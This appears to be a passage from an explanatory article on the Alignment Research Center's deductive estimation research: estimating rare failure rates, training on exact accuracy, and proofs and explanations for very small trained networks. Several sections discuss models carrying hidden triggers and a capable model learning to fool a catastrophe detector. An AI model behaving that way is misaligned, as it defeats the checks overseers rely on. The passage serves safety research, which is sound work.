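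The weights contain the trigger, so a deductive estimator could in principle take it into account. Nobody has yet demonstrated this on a trained language model, and tail forecasting is more usable for now.

### Losses with no slope

Sampling can also fail for an event that is not rare. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. It therefore needs a loss with a slope, which accuracy measured on samples does not have.

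Consider a classifier with a single adjustable number θ. It answers "positive" when its input x exceeds θ, but the right answer is "positive" when x exceeds 0. With a standard Gaussian input and θ = 1, it is wrong whenever x lies between 0 and 1, so its accuracy is 65.9%. Lowering θ slightly would raise the accuracy at a rate of 0.242 per unit. On any one sampled x, however, a small enough change in θ leaves the answer unchanged, so the measured slope is 0. Averaging these slopes over a million samples still gives 0. Differentiating the formula for the accuracy, 1.5 − Φ(θ) for positive θ, gives the correct slope.

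The usual remedy is to train on a smooth substitute, most often cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. But the weights with the lowest cross-entropy are generally not those with the highest accuracy. For instance, a small network can lower its cross-entropy by becoming less confident in answers that remain wrong, which uses capacity that could have corrected other answers.

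Wu trained small recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time and update a few hidden units after each. The task was to find the position of the second largest of n random numbers, so for 0.2, 1.5, −0.5 and 0.8 the answer is fourth. All the networks had fewer than 100 weights, too few to do this perfectly.

With three inputs, the accuracy has an exact formula. Each pattern of active and inactive ReLU units corresponds to a region of input space with flat sides that pass through the origin. Within a region the network is linear, so a few more flat boundaries separate right answers from wrong ones. Each piece cuts a polygon out of a sphere around the origin, and the probability that an input falls in the piece is the polygon's share of the sphere's surface. Girard's theorem gives the area of an N-sided polygon on a sphere of radius 1 as the sum of its angles minus (N − 2)π. For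 example, the inputs with three positive coordinates cut out a triangle with three right angles. Its area is 3π/2 − π = π/2, one eighth of the sphere's 4π.

Wu first trained a network with three hidden units on cross-entropy, reaching 83.8% accuracy. Training it further on the exact formula raised this to 85.4%, but continued training was unstable, and accuracy soon fell to 83.1% before recovering. With two hidden units, the exact formula raised accuracy only from 42.52% to 42.58%. Wu had counted ties between scores as half right. When Wu trained the same network to maximise accuracy with ties counted as wrong, it reached 46.2% by either measure. So training with an exact slope can still lead to poor weights, and a different objective may avoid them.

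For larger networks, Wu used a deduction-projection estimator called Gaussian Mixture Half-space Pruning (GMHP). It represents the inputs as a collection of Gaussians. At every ReLU, it splits each Gaussian in two, one for the inputs that make the unit active and one for the rest, and computes a new mean, covariance and probability for each half. It keeps only the 10,000 most probable Gaussians so that their number doesn't double at every unit. For each remaining Gaussian, it then estimates the probability that the right answer has the highest score.

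Wu compared GMHP with two objectives that use samples. Hook loss penalises a network unless the right answer's score leads the others by a set margin. Sigmoid separation replaces the sudden jump from wrong to right with a steep but smooth curve. Wu trained networks of 16 sizes on cross-entropy until they stopped improving, then continued training from those weights with each objective.

| Objective for further training | Uses samples? | Networks that improved, out of 16 | Average change in accuracy |
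|---|---|---|---|
| GMHP | No | 11 | +0.5 percentage points |
| Sigmoid separation | Yes | 14 | +1.6 percentage points |
| Hook loss | Yes | 4 | −2.0 percentage points |

GMHP's largest gain was 3.3 points, for a network that started at 42.8%. Wu calls GMHP's performance the first compelling case of a deductive estimator beating a traditional machine-learning method, and GMHP did beat cross-entropy on most of these networks. But sigmoid separation did better than GMHP on 13 of the 16. The flat loss was a problem only for naive sampling, and smoothing the jump solved it more effectively than deduction did. GMHP also relies on the simple geometry of this task, in which flat boundaries separate the right answers. Wu notes that it isn't clear how to extend the method to tasks with more complicated boundaries.

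### Training without running the network

Cumulant propagation also gives estimates with a slope, so gradient descent can use them directly. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with a method they call mechanistic distillation. In ordinary distillation, a small "student" network is trained to match the outputs of a larger "teacher" network on sampled inputs. In the mechanistic version, cumulant propagation estimates the average mismatch from the two networks' weights, without running either network on any input, and gradient descent adjusts the student's weights to reduce that estimate.

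The teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with four hidden layers. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary distillation using a comparable number of operations per step. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because their algorithm has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. The small widths probably also hurt efficiency.

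This kind of training does not require Gaussian inputs. Kirsten Fischer and colleagues had already trained small networks in 2022 on tasks such as MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They summarised the images of each digit by cumulants computed from the data, then propagated those cumulants deductively through the network.

### Training away a behaviour that never appears

The main reason for ARC's interest in such training is safety. Suppose that a catastrophic behaviour has probability 10⁻⁹ and that training uses 10 million samples. There is a 99% chance that the behaviour never occurs during training, in which case ordinary gradient descent receives no signal to remove it. A deductive estimate would give a signal at every step. In the example with three conditions, the logarithm of the estimate is

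log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃,

so training can lower it by making any one of the conditions less likely, even if nobody has ever seen all three together.

Adversarial training, the standard method for dealing with rare failures, searches for inputs that cause the failure and trains on them. Wu and Hilton point out that training against an importance-sampling estimate amounts to the same thing, because the estimate depends on finding such inputs. A deductive estimate needs only a distribution that includes them. ARC would also like to use distributions that nobody can sample from. Its example is a model that becomes dangerous when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. An adversarial tester can describe that input exactly without being able to write it down.

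ARC envisages two competing optimisers, one changing a distribution to make catastrophes more likely and the other changing a model to make them less likely. This requires a formal definition of a catastrophe, and ARC suggests using a detector built from existing AI models. A more capable model might learn to fool the detector, which ARC hopes to prevent with a separate method for flagging outputs that pass for unusual reasons. Wu adds that the definition would have to be strict enough that a harmless model could never meet it by accident, because false alarms could otherwise outweigh the tiny probability of a real catastrophe. The detector also makes the estimate harder to compute, because a deductive estimator has to track the distribution through both the model and the detector, which may be larger than the model.

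The input distribution needs a formal definition too. Wu and ARC both suggest using a generative model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data such as pictures of cats. The noise has a simple distribution, so the generator and the original network together form one large network with a known input distribution. But this adds another network to analyse, and the estimate covers only inputs the generator can produce. For a system that writes long replies or runs programs, the analysis would also have to cover every step and every program. Hilton agreed with a questioner that this sounds "kind of scarily ambitious".

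The hardest requirement is probably that the estimate stay accurate while training pushes it down. The average over fresh samples drawn at every step remains an unbiased estimate of the current failure rate, however training reached the current weights. A deductive estimate can become inaccurate because it depends on presumptions that training may invalidate. Suppose training reduces the probability of each of the three conditions from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ but also makes them always occur together. The estimate falls from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻²¹, while the true probability rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁷. The objective does not penalize this correlation, because the estimate is calculated on the presumption that the correlation is zero.

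Wu's recurrent networks provide a little evidence on this. In one network that Wu examined closely during training, GMHP underestimated the accuracy by many percentage points, but the true accuracy rose and fell with the estimate. An estimate can therefore be a good training target even if its value is wrong. But on five of the 16 networks, training to raise the estimate lowered the true accuracy, by as much as 3.1 points. GMHP became a worse target when Wu made it keep fewer Gaussians. Wu's explanation is that training improved accuracy in the regions the estimator still tracked and reduced it in those it had dropped. This is a problem for safety because a rare failure is likely to be in one of the smallest regions.

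Wu and colleagues don't expect their current algorithm to work throughout training. They suggest treating the weights as a structured part, which training has selected, plus a random part, and leave the details to future work. Until an estimator can track that structure as it forms, a falling estimate would be weak evidence that a behaviour that has never been observed had become less likely.

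## Trained networks: proofs and explanations for very small models

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks partly because its errors are unrelated to the weights that later combine them. Training can remove this advantage, because it selects weights for their effect on the output. Researchers have therefore started with trained networks small enough to study weight by weight. Good deductive estimates have been hard to find even for these networks, and strict proofs have been harder.

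### What training changes

Suppose a layer has 256 units, and an estimator's average for each unit is 0.01 too high or too low. The output adds up the units with weights of +1/16 or −1/16. If the signs of the weights are random, most of the errors cancel and the output's error is typically 0.01. If the signs happen to match those of the errors, every error adds to the total, so the output's error is 0.16 and its squared error is 256 times as large as in the random case.

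Training has no access to the estimator's errors, but it can produce such a match indirectly if the estimator ignores something that the task requires. For example, let a and b be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let c = ab. All three have mean 0 and every pair is uncorrelated, so an estimator that tracks only means and covariances estimates the average of abc as 0, although abc is always 1. The third-order cumulant here is 1, whereas in a random network of large width n, third-order cumulants are about 1/n. A network trained to check whether a string contains an odd number of 1s could well develop dependences of this kind.

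The Alignment Research Center (ARC) met this problem when it studied networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. For the least favourable output weights, the largest cumulants may be high-order ones, so ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work. It proposed instead to give the estimator an explanation made up of the Hermite coefficients of the whole function from the inputs to the final total. The cumulants of that total are an infinite sum of products of these coefficients. By late 2025 ARC could approximate the sum by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was looking for a faster method for other cases. The 2026 contest used only random networks, and AIcrowd described white-box methods for trained ones as "the ultimate goal, and remarkably hard".

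### A network with ten parameters

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center released AlgZoo, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. It has spent the longest on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, the task Wu used for training on accuracy. A network with d hidden units reads n numbers one at a time. After each number x, it replaces its hidden values h with

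ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x),

and after the last number it multiplies h by a third matrix, W_oh, to get a score for each position. The position with the highest score is its answer. The three matrices have d + d² + nd entries in total.

| Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | Best deductive estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
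| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

The second largest of two numbers is the smaller one. From its analysis of the ten-parameter network, ARC arrived at a version with hand-set weights that is always right. After this version receives the first number, x₀, its two units hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). Subtracting the second value from the first gives x₀, so after the network receives the second number, x₁, the units can hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The first position's score is x₁ − x₀, and the second's is x₀ − x₁. For the numbers 0.5 and 2, the scores are 1.5 and −1.5, so the network correctly picks the first position.

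The trained network's weights have the same signs but slightly different proportions. Because the network has no biases, the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, for some positive numbers a₀ and a₁. In four of the wedges, checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ ought to be equal, and training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.

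So the network changes its answer along a line tilted 1/4,096 of a radian from x₀ = x₁, and it is wrong only for inputs between the two lines. Counting both sides of the origin, these inputs span an angle of 1/2,048 of a radian. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is this angle divided by 2π, or about 1 in 13,000. That is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

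### Two ways to score an explanation

ARC's more practical score, also used in the tests on random networks, is the squared error for a given amount of computation. A single estimate can be right by luck, so ARC adds noise to the trained weights and averages the squared error over many noisy copies. A few arithmetic operations give the ten-parameter network's accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

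The other score, surprise accounting, measures how much of a result still looks like a coincidence once someone has explained it. It adds up, in bits, how much coincidence the explanation itself relies on and how unlikely the result remains given the explanation. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that returns TRUE for all 256 settings of its eight inputs.

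With no explanation, this is like 256 coin tosses that all come up heads, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR gate adds 1 bit, because it could have been an AND gate, but raises the chance of TRUE on each input to 3/4. The total falls to 1 + 256 log₂(4/3), or about 107 bits. A complete explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, gate by gate. Checking this takes 23 bits, and since a statement or its negation is always true, no surprise remains.

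ARC calls a network fully understood when the total surprise is at most the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights. Picking the best of 1,024 random candidates, for example, is 10 bits of optimisation. For the ten-parameter network, ARC counts 14 bits for checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in four of the wedges, and 22 for the two near-equalities, for a total of 40.

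The paper considers 40 a plausible match for the optimisation that training applied, since the near-equalities probably had to be learned, but it didn't measure that optimisation. The only firm limit it gives is the number of bits needed to store the weights, which would be 320 at 32 bits per weight. Calling even this network "fully understood" is therefore partly a judgement.

### From 32 parameters to 432

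The method for the ten-parameter network was close to brute force, because it went through the regions of input space one at a time. The 32-parameter network has too many regions for ARC to accept this method as an explanation. ARC instead used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together and produced two estimates that use different amounts of computation. It thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, though it is less sure than for the smaller one. The analysis again led to a better network with weights set by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

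In the 432-parameter network, each of 16 units can be active or inactive at each of 10 steps. That allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, and although many of them can't occur, far too many remain to check. ARC looked instead for units with a recognisable function. Two of them, which it numbers 2 and 4, are almost isolated from the rest. When the network reads a number x, their new values are approximately

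unit 2 = ReLU(old unit 2 + old unit 4)

unit 4 = ReLU(x − old unit 2 − old unit 4).

On the list 1, 3, 2, starting from zero, unit 2 takes the values 0, 1, 3 and unit 4 takes the values 1, 2, 0. Their sums are 1, 3, 3, the largest number so far at each step. Another unit subtracts the latest number from the largest so far, and two more each subtract it from the largest when one recent number is left out. Leaving out a number is useful because it lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest.

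ARC used the idea to design a network with 22 hidden units that is 99% accurate, but this design did not explain the trained network. Most of the trained network's other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to units in its design. The descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and the errors grow as more units are added. Without a way to estimate the effect of those errors, the analysis does not give a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough, and has set it as a public challenge.

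Martin Keane took up the challenge on the forum LessWrong and found that the hidden values follow a spiral over time, with the angle indicating a position in the list. The pattern of active units is also fairly stable after a large number arrives, so a single matrix can replace the steps that follow. This simplification is promising, but meeting the challenge would still require deriving these patterns from the weights and using them to estimate accuracy.

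Progress on structure in general has been slow too. Winer of ARC wrote in June 2026 that the organisation did not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type". On large models, Christiano points out in *Returning to ARC* that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but that nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

### Proofs about a maximum-finding transformer

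A proof is the strictest kind of deductive estimate because its bound can't be wrong. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) constructed such bounds for small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers from different random seeds to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

The transformers have a single attention head, which combines information from the four numbers in proportion to the attention it gives each one. Gross and colleagues examined the weight matrices and found that a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and that the head then copies whatever it attends to. The largest number therefore dominates the output. A separate direct path from the last number to the output has little effect.

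There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so one can prove the model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. A compact proof uses less computation and gives a lower bound on the accuracy. It consists of a program that calculates a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number does not exceed the true accuracy.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average over 151 networks) |
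|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92%, exact |
| Cubic proof | 34 million | at least 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic proof | 2 million | at least 70.2% |
| Same, with related quantities bounded separately | 2 million | at least 34.9% |
| Simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | at least 61.0% |
| Same, with a cruder bound on what the simplification omits | 4 million | at least 0.0003% |

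The cubic proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers. Attention averages the contributions of the numbers, so a list's result lies between the results for simpler lists. For example, to cover the list 3, 9, 5, 7, the proof checks lists such as 3, 9, 3, 7 and 5, 9, 5, 7. If the network is right on all the relevant simple lists, it must be right on the original list. The proof is called cubic because its computation grows as the cube of the vocabulary size.

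The sub-cubic proofs save more computation by assuming the worst case. For example, they assume the worst small number that could appear beside the maximum instead of checking each one. The accuracy they can prove depends heavily on how they combine such assumptions. Suppose one part of a score is +10 or −10, depending on some number y in the list, and another part is always the opposite. Their sum is always 0, but taking the minimum of each part separately gives −20, because the two minima assume different values of y. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this underestimation by moving the average effect of y from one part into the other before taking the minima. This raises the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

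They also found that a better understanding of a network allows a better proof. Many of the short proofs rely on the assumption that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. When this assumption was closer to the truth, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations of a network, where a tighter bound means the explanation is more accurate and a shorter proof means it is simpler.

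### How worst cases accumulate

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues identified is that small unexplained errors add up to bounds that are far too large. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, in which the pattern that represents the size of a number is about 620 times as strong as the next one. Ignoring the other patterns should therefore do little harm, but a proof that simplifies each matrix separately, to avoid multiplying them out, has to allow for the worst way the four remainders could combine. In an example from Topos Institute slides (2024), the exact error is about 1.8, while a bound worked out one matrix at a time is about 97, more than 50 times too large.

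In the earlier example with 256 units, a proof with no information about the signs would have to allow for an error of 0.16, even in a random network where the typical error is 0.01. A deductive estimate uses 0.01, on the presumption that the errors are unrelated. ARC concludes that provable guarantees are an unworkable long-term goal for large networks, because a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between parts, including those nobody has any reason to expect. Proving that something has no structure is generally very hard. For instance, nobody has proved that the digit 0 makes up a tenth of the digits of π, although treating the digits as random immediately suggests that it does.

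Later work has tried to construct the proofs automatically. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. If a layer can magnify differences between its inputs by at most a factor of K, then

error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + new error.

If K = 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.1, the bound after ten layers is 102. In the paper's tests on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but too loose to be informative for the whole model.

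Much of the error arises when several features affect the same unit at once. Training the crosscoder to avoid this made the features much easier to separate. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% before. This should tighten the bounds, but the paper does not claim that it makes them useful for a whole model.

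### What each method guarantees

The maximum-finding transformer is one of the few kinds of trained network on which researchers have tried both proofs and a deductive estimate. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) estimates the "soft accuracy" of a version that takes ten different numbers as input. Soft accuracy is the average probability that the model assigns to the right answer. For each possible maximum, the estimator represents the distribution of every relevant quantity with ten values, one for each tenth of the distribution. It calculates the attention scores before normalisation almost exactly, then assumes that the quantities it combines are independent.

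| Method | Result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 99.92% | Exact |
| Cubic proof | At least 95.3% | Certain |
| 10,000 random samples with 8 errors | At least 99.85% | Holds with 95% confidence |
| Wu's deductive estimate (ten-number version) | 99.992%, against a measured 99.990% | None |

Sampling is the best low-compute method for estimating accuracy on random lists. Its bound has a small chance of being wrong, but it is far tighter than the cubic proof's. The proof's bound is consistent with almost 790,000 failures among the 16.8 million inputs, but the network actually fails on only about 13,000.

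Wu's estimate was extremely close for the trained network but less accurate when Wu added random noise to the weights, averaging about 2.5 percentage points too high over 100 noisy copies. Because soft accuracy lies between 0 and 1, an estimate from 400 random samples has a typical error of 2.5 points or less. Repeating the deductive calculation would not reduce its error, because it gives the same answer every time. In comparing the two kinds of training, Wu and colleagues attribute the error in the deductive estimate of the loss entirely to bias and the error in the sampled estimate entirely to variance.

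The transformer also shows that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Wu's version has about 8,500 weights, roughly twenty times as many as the recurrent network on which ARC's attempt failed. But it has only one layer, and a short description covers most of what it does. The recurrent network applies the same dense matrix ten times, so an error in describing one unit can affect all the others at the next step.

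### Inputs without a formula

All of these networks have inputs with a simple known distribution. No such formula is known for the distribution of a chatbot's prompts, so Winer proposes learning the input distribution from samples and using deduction only to analyse the model. In the earlier example, where the input to ReLU(x) is Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, this method reaches the same accuracy as averaging the network's outputs with about a quarter fewer inputs.

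This gain depends on the inputs being Gaussian. Suppose x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its mean is still 0 and its variance is still 1, but the true average of ReLU(x) is 0.5, while the Gaussian formula gives 0.40 regardless of the number of inputs observed. Averaging the outputs for 1,000 inputs gives a typical error of 0.016. Winer accepts that the method probably needs some prior assumption about the form of the distribution. One of Winer's examples is a Gaussian passed through a generative model with random parameters. This is much more flexible than a plain Gaussian but still hard to justify for real conversations.

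A realistic description of prompts would probably have to be a trained network, which makes the division of labour less clear. Winer trusts samples from nature because nothing has optimised nature to fool people, but training has optimised the generator's weights. Training the generator separately would not obviously make it avoid prompts that expose another model's failures. It can still leave out a rare input, such as the hidden trigger discussed earlier, because its training data contained no examples of it. The generator might produce the trigger by recombining parts of other prompts, but if it doesn't, even a perfect analysis of the model will miss the failure.

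In a conversation, changing the model also changes the distribution of later inputs, because users respond to its replies. The part learned from samples would then have to describe how people react to replies, including replies that no model has given yet.

Christiano says ARC's most ambitious goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and separating "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving those goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

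## Can deduction always match sampling?

Deductive estimates have beaten sampling on wide random networks and on a trained network with ten parameters, but not on one with 432. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) nevertheless conjectures that deduction can match sampling on every computation if the estimator is given a suitable explanation. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The argument is that every surprising regularity has a reason, that a short explanation can capture it, and that an estimator with this explanation can do at least as well as sampling.

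### Outrageous coincidences

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the no-coincidence principle, which is that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. ARC gives Chebyshev's bias as an example. Odd primes leave remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Counting upward, the remainder-1 group doesn't take the lead until 26,861, though one might expect the two groups to take turns. The reason is that an even split applies, roughly, to primes and squares of primes counted together, with each square counting as half. All the squares of odd primes leave remainder 1, so that group has fewer primes.

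Some coincidences are luck. Hilton compares how improbable a coincidence is with how many bits it takes to specify. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten of them will. The principle applies only when coincidences are much more common than luck would produce.

Eric Neyman turned the idea into a formal conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of them would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so the chance that none did would be about

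(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, about 1,024 of the million or so inputs should give such an output, and the chance of none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that there is a fast program V, which takes a circuit and an explanation, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, V accepts some explanation of reasonable length (at most polynomial in the circuit's size)
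- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no explanation at all.

If the 99% were 100%, V would be a proof checker, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. The 1% allowance lets V accept evidence that falls short of proof. Neyman first considered a simpler coincidence, a circuit that always returns 1, but V could detect that without an explanation by trying a few random inputs.

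The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Neyman reports that ARC experimented with small reversible circuits that had the property, and that it was obvious from looking at them why they had it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, an outside analysis, shows that under a further assumption the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Refuting any of those versions would then refute the original too.

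In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for a neural network version of the conjecture, which required random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, they showed that this happens exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over standard Gaussian inputs. Tanh qualifies, but ReLU, which averages 0.40, does not. For two perpendicular inputs, a single layer of ReLU units produces a correlation of 1/π, or 0.32, over the random draw of weights, and the correlation approaches 1 with depth. Subtracting 0.40 from every ReLU output fixes this by making the average zero.

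Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their version is true. In it, the coincidence is that a random tanh network with n inputs and n outputs gives an all-negative output on none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of +1s and −1s. As stated, this does not seem rare enough. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so the expected number of such inputs is one, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. V would then have to accept explanations for far more than 1% of random networks. Looking at only half of the outputs would fix this, because the expected number would rise to 2^(n/2).

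ARC says that if its conjecture is false, it may lose confidence that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction.

### How short an explanation can be

The matching sampling principle limits the explanation's length to a constant multiple of the length of the network's parameters. ARC defends this limit by arguing that an object with much more structure than its size would itself be an outrageous coincidence. An explanation could still be as large as the network and just as hard for people to read, since only the estimator has to use it.

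Mike Winer of ARC suspects that the best explanations are a form of compression. The game-playing network AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. A short program can therefore describe the network completely, but an estimator would have to repeat the whole training run to use it. Winer suggests that an explanation might instead be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. The hope is that once such a program has captured all the structure, what remains behaves like random parameters, which estimators can already handle in some cases.

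David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that explanations are always short. One possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture that, for every multiple of 4, a square grid with that many rows can be filled with +1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. If pairs of rows are presumed independent, the expected number of such 100 × 100 grids is about 10⁻²⁴³⁰, yet algebraic constructions produce them. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but Matolcsi and colleagues at ARC found no simple argument that covers every multiple of 4. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has noticed.

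### How an explanation helps

The earlier circuit shows why an explanation should be enough to match sampling. It returns 1 on 49% of inputs and depends on only 10 of its 100 input bits. If its 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent coin tosses, their average would typically differ from 1/2 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a difference of 0.01 would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. Sampling can detect this difference with about 10,000 runs, which give a typical error of 0.005.

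Once the explanation has ruled out the other 90 bits, only the 1,024 settings of the remaining 10 bits are left, and their outputs can be treated as coin tosses. The average of 1,024 coin tosses typically differs from 1/2 by 0.016, so a difference of 0.01 is unremarkable. Running all 1,024 settings takes about a tenth as many runs as sampling needs just to detect that difference.

If the estimator is limited to N runs and guesses 1/2 for each untried setting, its expected squared error is (1,024 − N)/(4 × 1,024²), compared with 1/(4N) for sampling.

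| Runs N | Squared error, sampling | Squared error, deductive | Sampling's error is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.00024 | 103 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.00022 | 11 |
| 512 | 0.00049 | 0.00012 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.000006 | 44 |
| 1,024 | 0.00024 | 0 | – |

Deduction's advantage over sampling is smallest when the budget covers half of the settings, which is why ARC claims only that deduction can match sampling. When most of the remaining uncertainty is about unstructured details, both methods have to compute those details. ARC expects deduction to have a much larger advantage on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

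This reasoning is an intuition rather than a derivation. The no-coincidence principle is about extremely improbable events, while matching sampling requires a good estimate at every budget. ARC connects the two by arguing that if an estimator still does worse than sampling, its explanation must have left out some structure.

### The principle and its two repairs

Write M for an architecture, θ for its parameters, π for the explanation and ε for the tolerance. In ARC's first version, every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has a short explanation π, such that for every ε:

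- G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)].
- G is mechanistic, ARC's word for deductive.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the mean squared error of an estimate from 1/ε² samples. For ε = 0.01, G can take as long as about 10,000 runs, and its variance-normalised error must be at most 1/10,000.

This version has a flaw: π could simply contain the answer, and G could copy it out. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, c, called the context. The explanation has to be fixed without knowing c, and G then estimates the average output over x for a randomly chosen c. The error condition becomes

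E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].

For example, θ could be the weights of a chess program, c a starting position, and x the random choices made during a game, with an output of 1 for a win. An explanation no longer than the weights could not list the chance of winning from every position, so it has to contain more general information about how the program plays. G only has to be accurate on average over c, because c might encode an arbitrary program that π contains no information about.

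A random network fits this template with no θ. Its weights are the context, and it has no learned structure to explain. ARC compares its result on wide random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. It expects the inductive step, which would extend the result to trained networks, to be much harder.

The principle would also cover refined forms of sampling, because a refined sampler is itself a program that takes random numbers and returns an estimate. Applied to that program with ε = 1, the principle implies that some deductive estimator should match the sampler's accuracy in about the same time. If the principle is true, sampling led in the first phase of ARC's contest only because people had not yet found good enough deductive estimators.

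The repaired principle guarantees that an explanation exists, but not that anyone can find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version, in which a training algorithm T turns a random seed into parameters and an explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation, taking at most a constant multiple of T's time. The error is averaged over seeds as well as contexts. Because E has the seed, it can follow every step of training and record structure as it forms. If E takes as long as T, developing a model requires twice the computation, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

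### Random products

Outside neural networks, ARC has tested the principle on averages of random products. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) considers quantities of the form

E_x[F(c₁, x) F(c₂, x) ⋯ F(cₖ, x)],

where c₁ to cₖ are random. Different choices of F give different problems:

- **Half-spaces.** Each cᵢ is a random direction, and F is 1 if x is within 90° of it. The average is the share of directions that meet all k conditions.
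- **3-SAT.** Each cᵢ is a random clause such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅". The average is the share of true/false assignments that satisfy every clause.
- **Permanents.** Here x is a random way of choosing one entry from each row and column of a matrix of random 0s and 1s. The average is the share of choices in which every chosen entry is 1.

The presumption of independence gives 1/2ᵏ for half-spaces and (7/8)ᵏ for 3-SAT. To improve on this, ARC uses a deduction-projection estimator, which multiplies in one factor at a time, simplifying the product after each step. It keeps the parts that are most likely to matter when it multiplies in the remaining random factors. For half-spaces, these parts are low-degree polynomials.

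Suppose two half-spaces have directions 60° apart. The first factor expands to 1/2 + 0.399t + …, where t is the component of x along the first direction. An estimator that keeps only the constant gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. Keeping the linear term adds 0.399² × cos 60°, or 0.080, for an estimate of 0.330. The true answer is (180 − 60)/360, or 0.333. In n dimensions, with a budget equivalent to N samples, ARC keeps polynomials up to the largest degree d for which nᵈ ≤ N. For 100 dimensions and 10,000 samples, d is 2.

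ARC's methods roughly match or beat sampling on half-spaces and 3-SAT, up to logarithmic factors, but are further behind on permanents of matrices of 0s and 1s. Permanents of matrices of random +1s and −1s are easy to estimate because their terms are uncorrelated, so the method from the Liouville example works.

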